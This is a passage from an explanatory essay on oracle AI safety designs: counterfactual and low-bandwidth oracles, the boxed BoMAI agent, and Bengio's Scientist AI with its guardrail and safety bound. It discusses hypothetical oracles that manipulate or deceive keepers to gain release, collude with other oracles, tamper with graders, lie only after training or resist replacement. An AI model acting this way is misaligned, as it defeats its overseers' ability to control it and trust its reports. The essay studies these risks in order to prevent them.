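Reinforcement learning does create a preference. The model tries different announcements and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well, so it can learn that 99 per cent scores better than 2 per cent. Treutlein and Hudson give two common methods as examples, policy gradients, which adjust the model directly towards higher expected scores, and Q-learning, which estimates a score for every possible announcement and picks the highest.

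Developers could also bring the preference back by accident if they keep whichever model has the best record. Among a hundred supervised models, the one with the best record will have settled on 99 per cent and will cause bank runs, even though every update to it was of the safe kind.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, writes in *Partial Agency* that people were using three names for roughly this safe kind of learning: "myopia", "stop-gradients" and Demski's own "directionality". The last is perhaps the clearest. A directional learner changes its beliefs to fit the world without changing the world to fit them.

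Even a directional learner can make people more predictable. Someone might ask an oracle every morning what they will have for lunch, and often go along with the answer. Because its guesses often turn out right, the oracle becomes more confident in them, and the person's lunches become more regular. This results from the interaction between the two, even though nobody trained the oracle to produce it.

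A model trained only on past events gains nothing during training by learning to manipulate outcomes. Once people use it, however, it will face questions whose answers depend on what it says. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of the model, one that makes the forecast match the model's beliefs and one that updates those beliefs in light of the forecast. The game is stable only when the forecast is self-consistent, meaning that the model still believes it after accounting for the effect of announcing it. The model's starting point and search method determine which self-consistent forecast it reaches.

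They consider such an oracle safer than a score-maximiser because it reports its real beliefs and doesn't choose among answers to serve a goal. But they think the safest oracle would predict only things it can't influence. They also warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions, even if training rewarded the right behaviour.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that keeping the oracle ignorant of its own existence wouldn't solve the problem. The oracle might notice that some system's predictions always seem to come true, without realising that it is that system. To forecast the bank's future, it could then work out what that system would predict and give the same answer.

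### Forecasts used to choose between plans

A forecast can also affect events by determining which plan people try. Suppose a ministry will adopt whichever of two plans for reducing hospital infections has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A has a 60 per cent chance of working, and plan B has a 5 per cent chance. If the oracle is honest, the ministry adopts plan A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that plan A has no chance, the ministry adopts plan B and doesn't discover the lie, because it never tries plan A. The oracle's expected error then falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

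As *Joint Scoring Rules* recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that forecasts of this kind can't in general be relied on to lead to the best action. Chen and colleagues showed the following year that the decision maker can get accurate forecasts by choosing partly at random, so that every available action has some chance of being taken. The ministry would then sometimes adopt a plan it believed was bad, which is hard to defend when patients' lives are at stake.

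*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes using several predictors that compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses. With two oracles, each one's score might be its own result minus its rival's. If both know the odds for plan B, getting the ministry to adopt it makes the outcome easier for both to predict, so neither gains an advantage. This also weakens the worry that several oracles might agree on the same lie, because a lie that helped both equally would leave their scores unchanged.

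Competition of this kind suits a choice between plans, but it could make a bank run more likely. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two rival forecasts. If both oracles announce a 2 per cent chance of a run, customers stay calm. But if one switches to 99 per cent, the average becomes 50.5 per cent, customers panic, and a run almost certainly follows. The oracle that switched then has a far more accurate forecast than its rival, so each has a strong incentive to cause the run before the other does.

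### Who chooses what to publish

Suppose the developers overcome these difficulties and build an honest oracle with no preference among self-consistent answers. It tells the newspaper that a forecast of either 2 per cent or 99 per cent would be right if published. Someone still has to decide which to print, and greater accuracy won't help them, because either one would be accurate.

Almost everyone would rather avoid a bank run, so a regulator might publish the lowest self-consistent number every time. But if customers found out about this policy, a low number would reassure them less. Their reaction to each forecast would change, and 2 per cent might no longer be self-consistent. Publishing both numbers wouldn't solve the problem either, because f describes how customers react to a single forecast, not how they would react to two.

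People could instead ask a "counterfactual oracle" what would happen if nobody heard its answer. Bengio and colleagues suggested something similar in 2025, where the AI makes predictions as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Their 2026 design includes a guardrail that can withhold a harmful answer. Somebody must still decide when to use such a forecast and which effects count as harmful.

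The choice is much harder when people disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose an oracle finds two election forecasts that would each be accurate if published. Giving a candidate a 30 per cent chance of winning would make that forecast accurate by discouraging the candidate's supporters and donors, while a forecast of 70 per cent would become accurate by encouraging them. Whoever chooses the forecast will probably also be choosing the winner, and it is hard to think of anyone both candidates would trust to do that.

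## Oracle designs that remove the motive to manipulate

An oracle with goals will manipulate people if that helps it get what it wants. Some designs change the oracle's rewards so that it gains nothing by manipulating anyone, even if it is brilliant and selfish. One such technique is utility indifference. Suppose an oracle expects to earn another 8 points if its keepers leave it running and nothing if they switch it off. It has a reason to stop them from switching it off. If they give it 8 points whenever they switch it off, that reason disappears, though the oracle still doesn't care about its keepers. They have to get the amount right, because an oracle that received 9 points would try to provoke them into switching it off.

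In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply the same thinking to an oracle's answers. They assume that at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximiser would give that answer. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic because nobody knows how powerful such a system might become, and a design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones.

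### Rewards for unread answers

If the keepers always shut the oracle down without reward before reading its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by occasionally hiding an answer from the keepers. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether the answer is erased. Usually it isn't, and the keepers shut the oracle down without reward before reading the answer. If the answer is erased, nobody ever reads it, but an automatic system keeps a copy, compares it with what later happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

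Let F be the quantity people want to know, *o* the oracle's answer and S(F, *o*) a proper score. Let I be 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, *o*).

With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, the expected reward is

E[R | *o*] = 0.01 × E[S(F, *o*) | I = 1].

The oracle earns no reward in the other 99 per cent of cases, when people read its answer, so nothing they do in response can increase its reward. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

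In the earlier bank example, a published forecast of 99 per cent caused a run and therefore scored better than a forecast of 2 per cent. Suppose the chance of a run is also 2 per cent when no forecast appears, and the score is 1 minus the squared error. A forecast of 2 per cent now has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9804, or about 0.0098. A forecast of 99 per cent has an expected reward of about 0.0004, because it counts only when customers haven't seen it and a run is still unlikely.

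The oracle's answers can be any length, and the keepers can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also let it choose what to report, for example by asking it to name the winner of an election and give a probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe scores that reward both giving an honest probability and naming the most likely candidate. Under one such score, an honest answer with probability *p* is worth *p*² on average. If three candidates have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, naming the first is worth 0.25, the second 0.09 and the third 0.04.

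The automatic system can only grade a forecast against a definite result. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must be prepared to test it even when the device has erased the forecast. Otherwise the oracle gains nothing by working out whether the treatment works.

The counterfactual oracle suits warnings, because a town that asks about floods wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and that is what the oracle predicts. But when the answer is erased, about one time in a hundred, the town has to go without a forecast. If its officials asked a second oracle instead, the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

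The same feature prevents the oracle from telling people what will happen once they know its answer. In the earlier motorway example, if jams occur on 90 per cent of holiday weekends when drivers hear no forecast, the oracle will announce a 90 per cent chance of a jam. Most drivers would then stay at home, and the real chance would fall to 10 per cent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published answers. The correct published forecast for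 that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback on only one answer in a hundred, so 10,000 graded answers take about a million questions. A commenter under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* worried that a reward of zero for every published answer could confuse a learning system, since good and bad answers would earn the same reward. Another suggested not training on published answers at all. Wei Dai (2019) explains the design in much the same way in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The random choice comes after the system has answered, so the system cannot give good answers only to the questions that will be graded.

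### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle, from the same 2017 paper, chooses from a list of answers that its keepers believe are safe. A choice among eight answers carries three bits of information (2³ = 8), far too few for a persuasive speech or a computer program. The oracle might still prefer an answer that would set it free, but it can't give an answer that isn't on the list.

This oracle receives its reward after people have read its answer and acted on it. Suppose investors list eight companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week. The reward might be (8 − *r*)/7, where *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best company, about 0.71 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

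People can therefore ask about things they could not define in advance. A foundation might list some research projects and ask the oracle which to fund. It would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the judges decide for themselves what counts as better, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what the judges were looking for.

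Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can benefit from a self-fulfilling prediction, such as naming a share that will rise only because investors buy whatever it names. The paper recommends questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Under this condition, a forecast can increase the lead of a company that would have come first anyway, but it cannot lift a company from last place to first.

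The keepers may also put something dangerous on the list. They could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones, but nobody knows that length, and length is a poor guide to what people will do with an answer. A general who asks whether to launch a missile needs only a one-bit answer. In the earlier traffic example, an oracle choosing among three plans could still get a data centre built.

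A low-bandwidth oracle should care less about the data centre, because its reward depends only on the present question. But it can't be rewarded until somebody can judge the answer. If the foundation needs ten years to compare its two research projects, the oracle stands to gain during that time from anything that raises its score, including the effects of its own answer.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, which has to collect its whole reward before its answer can affect the outside world. A human operator enters a sealed room containing the computer, and the door locks. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero for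 any remaining steps. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ,

the rewards for the *m* steps of the current episode. It could try to persuade the operator to go out and build it a factory, but its rewards would be final before the first brick was laid. "Myopic" refers to this short-sightedness.

BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about. It considers an enormous number of possible models of the world and plans with the one that is most probable given its experience. In some episodes it lets a human mentor choose its actions, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor.

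Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because people learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them. BoMAI also consults the mentor less and less. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. The squares of the consultation probabilities therefore have a finite sum. For example, if the chance of a consultation in the *n*th episode were 1/*n*, this sum would be finite, and BoMAI would consult the mentor about 14 times in its first million episodes.

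Safety is harder to prove, because BoMAI must learn that events outside cannot help it. Two models may fit everything it has seen. In one, its reward is the number the operator types. In the other, its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, so BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting something that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, BoMAI can't tell from experience which model is right.

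BoMAI therefore favours models that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight to about a thousandth. A model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world while the door is shut.

The proof rests on two main assumptions:

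1. The truth about BoMAI's surroundings and about the mentor's behaviour is among the possibilities it considers.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model that would give it a reason to meddle outside needs more memory than the true model does.

If both hold and nobody has tampered with the computer, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The evidence for the second is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs that had done well on a public set of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, but that comparison is very different from one between a room and a planet.

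The proof also doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before BoMAI is safe. The designers argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that its rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. This seems plausible, but a design meant to contain a superintelligence needs stronger assurance that its early episodes are safe.

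BoMAI also has a reason to give answers that sound right even when they are wrong. A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen's forum post about the design, imagined an operator asking whether certain symptoms called for emergency treatment. If they did, BoMAI would have reason to answer no, because an operator who leaves to see a doctor stops giving it rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive people, but they think people could recover. If a solution proved faulty, a team could go back in and ask for the best argument against the next one. BoMAI might also threaten the operator with some disaster outside, but it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could go home and do nothing.

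Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty in a comment on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. People who ask a short-sighted system to design an advanced nanomachine want a machine that will do good far away and long after the answer. The design must account for those distant effects, even if the system doesn't care about the future. BoMAI would have no motive to hide a trap in such a design, but it would also have no motive to correct a dangerous mistake that the operator couldn't spot from inside the room.

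### When there are several oracles

The calculation for the counterfactual oracle assumed that it was the only one. Suppose two companies each run one, with separate 1 per cent chances of erasure. When the device erases the first oracle's answer, there is a 99 per cent chance that people are reading the second's. The second oracle could use its answer to get people to build an AI that makes the first one's forecast come true, and the first could do the same for the second. Each would gain from the other's published answer, though not from its own. They could do this without communicating if each could predict the other's choice.

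One random draw that erased every oracle's answer at once would prevent this, because people would have no answers to read whenever the oracles were scored. But everyone who owned such an oracle would have to take part, including anyone who kept theirs secret. Designers could instead build an oracle that treats the other oracle's choice as fixed. That might also fail, because an oracle of a different design could commit to the bargain first, giving theirs a good reason to go along.

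Low-bandwidth oracles can collude more simply, because they earn their rewards when people read their answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who trust messages of up to five bits but want to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, each half may be harmless even though the combined message gets the oracles released. The keepers can avoid this by checking the first half and settling its reward before they ask for the second, but half an answer is often impossible to check.

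BoMAI's locked door keeps out anything that another copy might cause during the episode, but the operator could still arrive already determined to give the maximum reward, perhaps because of advice that another copy gave the week before. That would be much harder to arrange than a message split in two, but a better door wouldn't prevent it.

### Whether the oracle wants its reward

Developers train a neural network with rewards or corrections because they cannot write a goal into it directly. The network may end up with a different goal from the one they intended, if that goal happened to produce the same behaviour in training. Researchers call the task of making the two goals match inner alignment.

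The discussion under Dai's post compares several systems that would give the same forecasts and earn the same scores in training unless one of them found an opportunity to cheat. One tries to make its forecast match the outcome. Another tries to make the grading computer record a small error, and would tamper with that computer if it could. A third would change the outcome to match its forecast if it had the chance. The designers need a system that would ignore a way to influence the outcome even after finding one, and a participant called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

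The training method affects whether an oracle tries to influence future questions. One commenter described a method that scrambles a network whenever it fails a question and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. After a very long time, the surviving network would probably be one that helped itself succeed on future questions, even though the method evaluates only the present one. The usual methods correct each answer separately and have no obvious tendency to produce such networks. Another commenter thought they might still produce far-sighted systems if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find.

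The grader is also a weak point. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that it is a physical machine, and that making it hard to hack raises the same problems as building a secure box. The reply was that a machine which only compares two stored numbers should be much harder to corrupt than a human judge. That holds while the keepers control the machine, but Dai pointed out that a hostile government or AI might seize it before grading, and that an oracle which foresaw this might tailor its answers to its future grader.

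A commenter under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* complained that such designs rely on engineers outwitting a superintelligence. Another replied that this is true of AI safety as a whole. The complaint would be much weaker if the motive to manipulate were gone, because nothing would be working against the engineers. But they would have to know that training had removed the motive, and they couldn't learn this from good answers alone.

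### Why not build a friendly AI instead?

*Thinking inside the box* raises a dilemma about controlling an oracle's motives. The oracle is dangerous if people can't control them, but if they can, they could presumably give a free AI safe motives too and wouldn't need an oracle. LessWrong's entry on oracles gives a stronger version of the argument. An oracle with goals can change the world through its answers, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Its builders would therefore need a complete specification of human values, which would let them build a friendly AI directly.

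The counterfactual oracle is a good reply to the stronger version. Its reward, I × S(F, *o*), depends on a forecast, an outcome and whether anyone could read the forecast. It has no term for how bad a bank run is or how much a life is worth. A benevolent AI that acted on its own would need to judge such things correctly, so at least on paper, making an AI indifferent requires specifying much less than making it benevolent.

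Even people with opposed values could agree on such a narrow goal. Armstrong's *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* gives the extreme example of Hitler and Gandhi, who would both tell an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. A commenter objected that both might also tell a genie to obey their commands. The reply was that this instruction defines a genie but doesn't make it safe, because a safe genie would have to understand what its master intended in unusual cases.

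Indifference only keeps an oracle from adding its own aims to those of the person asking, so an oracle used by Hitler would still be a disaster for everyone else. It also doesn't protect people from careless questions. Another commenter imagined someone asking how to minimize the number of future human deaths and receiving a gene to insert into their DNA. If the gene stopped people from having children, fewer people would be born and later die, so an oracle could give that answer without wishing anyone harm. The counterfactual oracle avoids this trap if its keepers ask only for forecasts, but BoMAI doesn't, because it proposes plans.

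The dilemma conflates two tasks, specifying a goal and getting a machine to adopt it. Oracle designs make the specification far shorter, but they do much less to make training reliable. Developers who can't train a network to pursue only the accuracy of unread forecasts have little hope of training one to pursue human welfare. Even if they could train the first network, they would still have to work out how to specify human welfare.

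Armstrong still preferred to start with an oracle that could help design a friendly AI, because he thought people were much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. Developers would then first face the training problem with a goal that could be written in one line, but they would still need to solve it before trusting the oracle's advice about anything harder.

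## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI are both designed to maximize a reward, and their designers try to ensure that manipulation won't earn it. Scientist AI is an attempt to build an oracle that has no preferences. Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI inside the box, rather than box a finished superintelligence as older proposals do, and to train it in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences.

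### From a proposal to a research organisation

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed Scientist AI with twelve co-authors in February 2025. The system would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and eventually help people build a superintelligence safely. They also expected it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it.

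LawZero (2025) announced its launch that June as a Montreal nonprofit with more than 15 researchers. It chose to be a nonprofit to protect its work from market and government pressure. According to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025), it started with $30 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn, who had discussed much the same idea with Karnofsky in 2011.

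The 2025 paper contained no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* supplied the mathematics in July 2026. "Disinterested" here means having no stake in the outcome.

### How the system answers a question

Suppose a hospital asks whether a new compound lowers blood pressure. Most of the available evidence is text claiming that it does or doesn't. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, so if nine out of ten web pages praise the compound, most of the model's answers probably will too.

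Scientist AI's developers would first rewrite every source as a statement that is definitely true. Most sources become records of the form "someone claimed X", with the author, place and date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements are written simply as "X". In 2025, for example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The society did write this, but the system must use all its evidence to judge whether the Earth accelerates upward. Even "Hello!" becomes a true statement when it is recorded with the name of the speaker. The 2026 paper specifies what this rewriting must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished program for it.

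A predictor then estimates how probable a statement is. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior estimate and updating it on all the data. Say that 10 per cent of similar compounds work. The manufacturer claims that this one does, but it would claim that anyway, so its claim changes nothing. Then an independent trial reports success. If such trials report success for 80 per cent of compounds that work and 5 per cent of those that don't, the probability that the compound works becomes

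(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

The real target covers an enormous number of statements at once, with a prior that favours short causal explanations. No computer could calculate it exactly, so the developers would train a neural network to approximate it.

For harder questions, another trained network, the explainer, generates statements that might bear on the answer, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. If someone asks whether a bridge will close this winter, the explainer might generate "the bearings are corroded". Suppose the predictor puts the chance of corrosion at 30 per cent, and the chance of closure at 80 per cent with corrosion and 5 per cent without it. The chance of closure is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5 per cent. The system can average over several sets of statements and show the statements to the user.

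Whenever a source claims X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. This makes the predictor estimate how likely X is to be true, even in subjects where nobody has measured anything directly.

### The guardrail

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and measures the increase in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of harm. If that chance is 0.1 per cent without the answer and 0.4 per cent with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.39, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

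Someone has to define the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think the guardrail can work with a less robust definition, partly because the predictor can evaluate harm cautiously under each of several interpretations.

The guardrail also depends on it being safe not to answer, which it isn't if a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact. Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a limit of 0.5 per answer, but if their effects add, they raise the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A real system would therefore need a limit on the total increase as well, and the paper leaves the details to future work.

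### Training that ignores consequences

The guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, so it would be useless if training had given the predictor an incentive to distort them. The main protection is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards a model for the effects of its answers.

Developers would violate it by keeping whichever version of a predictor had been most accurate in use. As with the bank-run forecasts, this can select a version that makes its own forecasts come true. For example, a forecast of a busy week might lead hospitals to open extra beds and fill them with patients they would otherwise have sent home.

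Training on users' ratings breaks the rule too, because a user's satisfaction is a consequence of the answer. The developers may train the predictor to answer questions about the future, including the effects of its own answers. They may also record what happened after it answered and add this to the training data for a later predictor. But they may not use those results to correct the present predictor or to choose between versions of it. Over several generations, forecasts could still shape the world that later predictors learn from, although no predictor would have been rewarded for this.

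The paper also gives a mathematical definition. Roughly, if two sets of futures are indistinguishable under the prior, training must treat a predictor the same way as its mirror image, in which those futures are swapped. An example simplified from the paper shows what this rules out.

A counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one every minute. A predictor publishes the probability that the next move will be up, and any figure it publishes between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the real probability. Because every forecast in that range is correct, the predictor could steer the counter to 10 without ever being inaccurate. It would announce 75 per cent whenever the counter is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

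Left and right are mirror images here, so a symmetrical predictor that announces 75 per cent at +4 must announce 25 per cent at −4. The predictor that steers towards +10 announces 75 per cent at both, which breaks the symmetry. But one that always pushes the counter back to zero announces 25 per cent at +4 and 75 per cent at −4, which is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues point out that the definition therefore excludes some kinds of steering and allows others.

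It is also hard to apply outside such simple worlds, because a future with a war isn't the mirror image of a future without one. The paper says outsiders would find the property difficult to verify from a model's behaviour. They would have to inspect the training process, which developers can at least control and document.

### The safety bound

A training process that ignores consequences could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's central theorem limits the probability of this:

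P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with using a system that never answers.

Before training, a network's settings are random, so it could be any one of many predictors. The two factors come from sorting these predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

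Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band (R_shell = 10⁻⁹) and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common (C_bad = 10³). The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. This is because, whichever band the trained predictor falls into, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands cannot be higher.

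The bands are needed because training is extremely good at finding networks that rarely arise at random. Almost no random network can forecast the weather, but many trained ones can. That improvement moves a network into a band with lower loss, so it doesn't count towards C_bad. C_bad only covers whether training favours dangerous predictors over others that are about equally accurate.

The paper argues that both factors should be small, though it doesn't estimate either and states that neither is directly computable in practice. If, for example, a mental health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only after the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each of them, the harm would require 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

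Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the intuition that R_shell is tiny depends heavily on something like independence, and one flaw can cause thousands of errors. A predictor that underestimated how easily people become dependent on a chatbot might misjudge nearly all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw in some band, and the flaw was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 10⁻³. With a C_bad of 10³, the bound would then be 1, which gives no protection.

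The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training selects for harm. Training could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it does select for. For example, a predictor that ignored rare side effects might be simpler, and so easier for training to find. The paper suggests testing for this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

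The paper's appendix gives a weaker result that does not depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so the system becomes as safe as that posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Every real predictor will fall short of the honest posterior, however, and the result does not guarantee the safety of a predictor that does.

### What the bound does not cover

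The theorem is about a predictor that develops hidden goals, or behaves as if it had them. Its authors exclude several other dangers:

- People may deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm.
- The predictor may make honest mistakes because it has too little data or computing power.
- Developers may build an unsafe agent on top of it.
- Somebody may tamper with the data or the prior.
- Several predictors may interact in harmful ways.

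Leaving out honest mistakes is a serious omission, because a single one can cause a disaster. If a predictor wrongly reports that a virus can't spread between people, the error could do great harm even if it isn't part of a pattern.

In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI, partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. He also said that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. The mathematics does not stop someone with access to the code from doing this.

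### Goals absorbed from human text

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio argues that language models pick up writers' goals along with the patterns in their writing. People often write about staying alive and keeping control of their circumstances, so a model that imitates them may resist being replaced even though nobody gave it a survival goal.

Scientist AI's records are meant to prevent this. If a deposed king's diary says "I will do anything to keep my throne", an ordinary model learns to write sentences like that. Scientist AI's predictor learns that the king wrote it and tries to explain why. Similarly, if a web page tells AI systems to ignore their instructions, the predictor treats the text as a record of what the page contains rather than as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against such attacks, but haven't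 demonstrated it.

The predictor must still model people's goals to explain what they write. According to the paper, it should also be able to do what a language model does, because a user could ask how probable each possible next word is in a given document. Asking this repeatedly would generate text, which would bring back the imitation of people, though at the user's request.

Evan Hubinger and co-authors examined the danger of such requests in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Suppose someone asks a predictor to produce a brilliant paper on AI safety from 2040. The predictor may estimate that a superhuman AI probably wrote the best papers of that year, and that this AI may have had hidden aims. Even if the predictor has no aims of its own, an accurate prediction could then reproduce what a dangerous AI would write, including a subtle flaw meant to help that AI escape control.

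The best protection is to ask the predictor what is true rather than what somebody would write. Whether a safety method works, for example, doesn't depend on who describes it in 2040. Bengio and colleagues also argue that when a malicious agent may have influenced the data, an honest posterior can contain a model of that agent without being one. If the posterior gives the agent substantial probability, it should also give a high probability to the harm the agent would do, which makes the guardrail more likely to withhold an answer.

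This reply is good as long as somebody asks the second question. A predictor that can reproduce a hidden flaw should usually be able to recognise one, but a user who asked only for the paper might never learn of the flaw if the guardrail checked for some other harm.

### Goals that arise during training

Scientist AI also faces the inner alignment problem, because training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goals. That planner might answer honestly during training and later tell the guardrail that dangerous actions are safe.

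Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor needs a coordinated pattern of false answers to cause serious harm, whether those answers come from a hidden planner or from ordinary errors, and that such patterns should be rare at every level of accuracy. Training must also include enough questions about safety that false answers to them increase the loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long deception harder to carry out.

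These measures would make a hidden planner less likely to succeed, but the reply mostly relies on the same two unmeasured factors. A planner that could tell training from real use could answer perfectly throughout training and lie only afterward, so training would never penalize its lies. Bengio told Wiblin that today's AI systems are likely to know when people are testing them. He was talking about conventionally trained models, but a predictor intelligent enough to be worth consulting might well notice the difference too. It also wouldn't need memory if it could work out each time what it would have said before.

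### Knowledge that the predictor does not report

A network can contain information that never appears in its answers. Suppose a network learns to recognise cracks in a bridge from vibration data, but was also trained on thousands of inspection reports by people who had no such data. If someone asks about the bridge's condition, the network may predict what an inspector would write and answer that the bridge is sound, even if it has detected cracks. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

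Scientist AI's developers hope to ask for that knowledge directly. The predictor has learned to distinguish "Is the bridge cracked?" from "What would an inspector say?" The explainer must also state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor's final answer depends on the probabilities it assigns to them. A reason that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion should make the probabilities inconsistent and increase the loss.

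The approach then depends on what the plain form comes to mean. Nobody directly observes other people's motives, for example, so in questions about them "X is true" might come to mean "a well-informed person would say X". The paper argues that one real fact is a simpler explanation than many separate opinions. If a compound does lower blood pressure, that fact explains the trial results, the patients' stories and the doctors' letters. This seems right when people's errors are unrelated, but when everyone makes the same mistake for the same reason, the shared mistake is also a simple explanation.

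The paper calls this an assumption and proposes ways to test it. Researchers could ask the same question in both forms, then rephrase or translate it and check whether the answers are consistent. The paper also accepts that the wider problem remains partly unsolved, because a network may hold information that it can't put into words. This affects the safety bound only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of false answers, but an engineer asking about the bridge needs more than the absence of such a pattern.

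### Whether a predictor can do science without acting

Another objection is that nobody can learn what causes what just by reading. People who take a drug may live longer because it works or because healthier people choose to take it, and more records of the same kind won't show which. To find out, someone has to give the drug to some people and not to others. An AI that learns by trial and error can run such tests itself, while Scientist AI's predictor has to learn from a fixed set of data.

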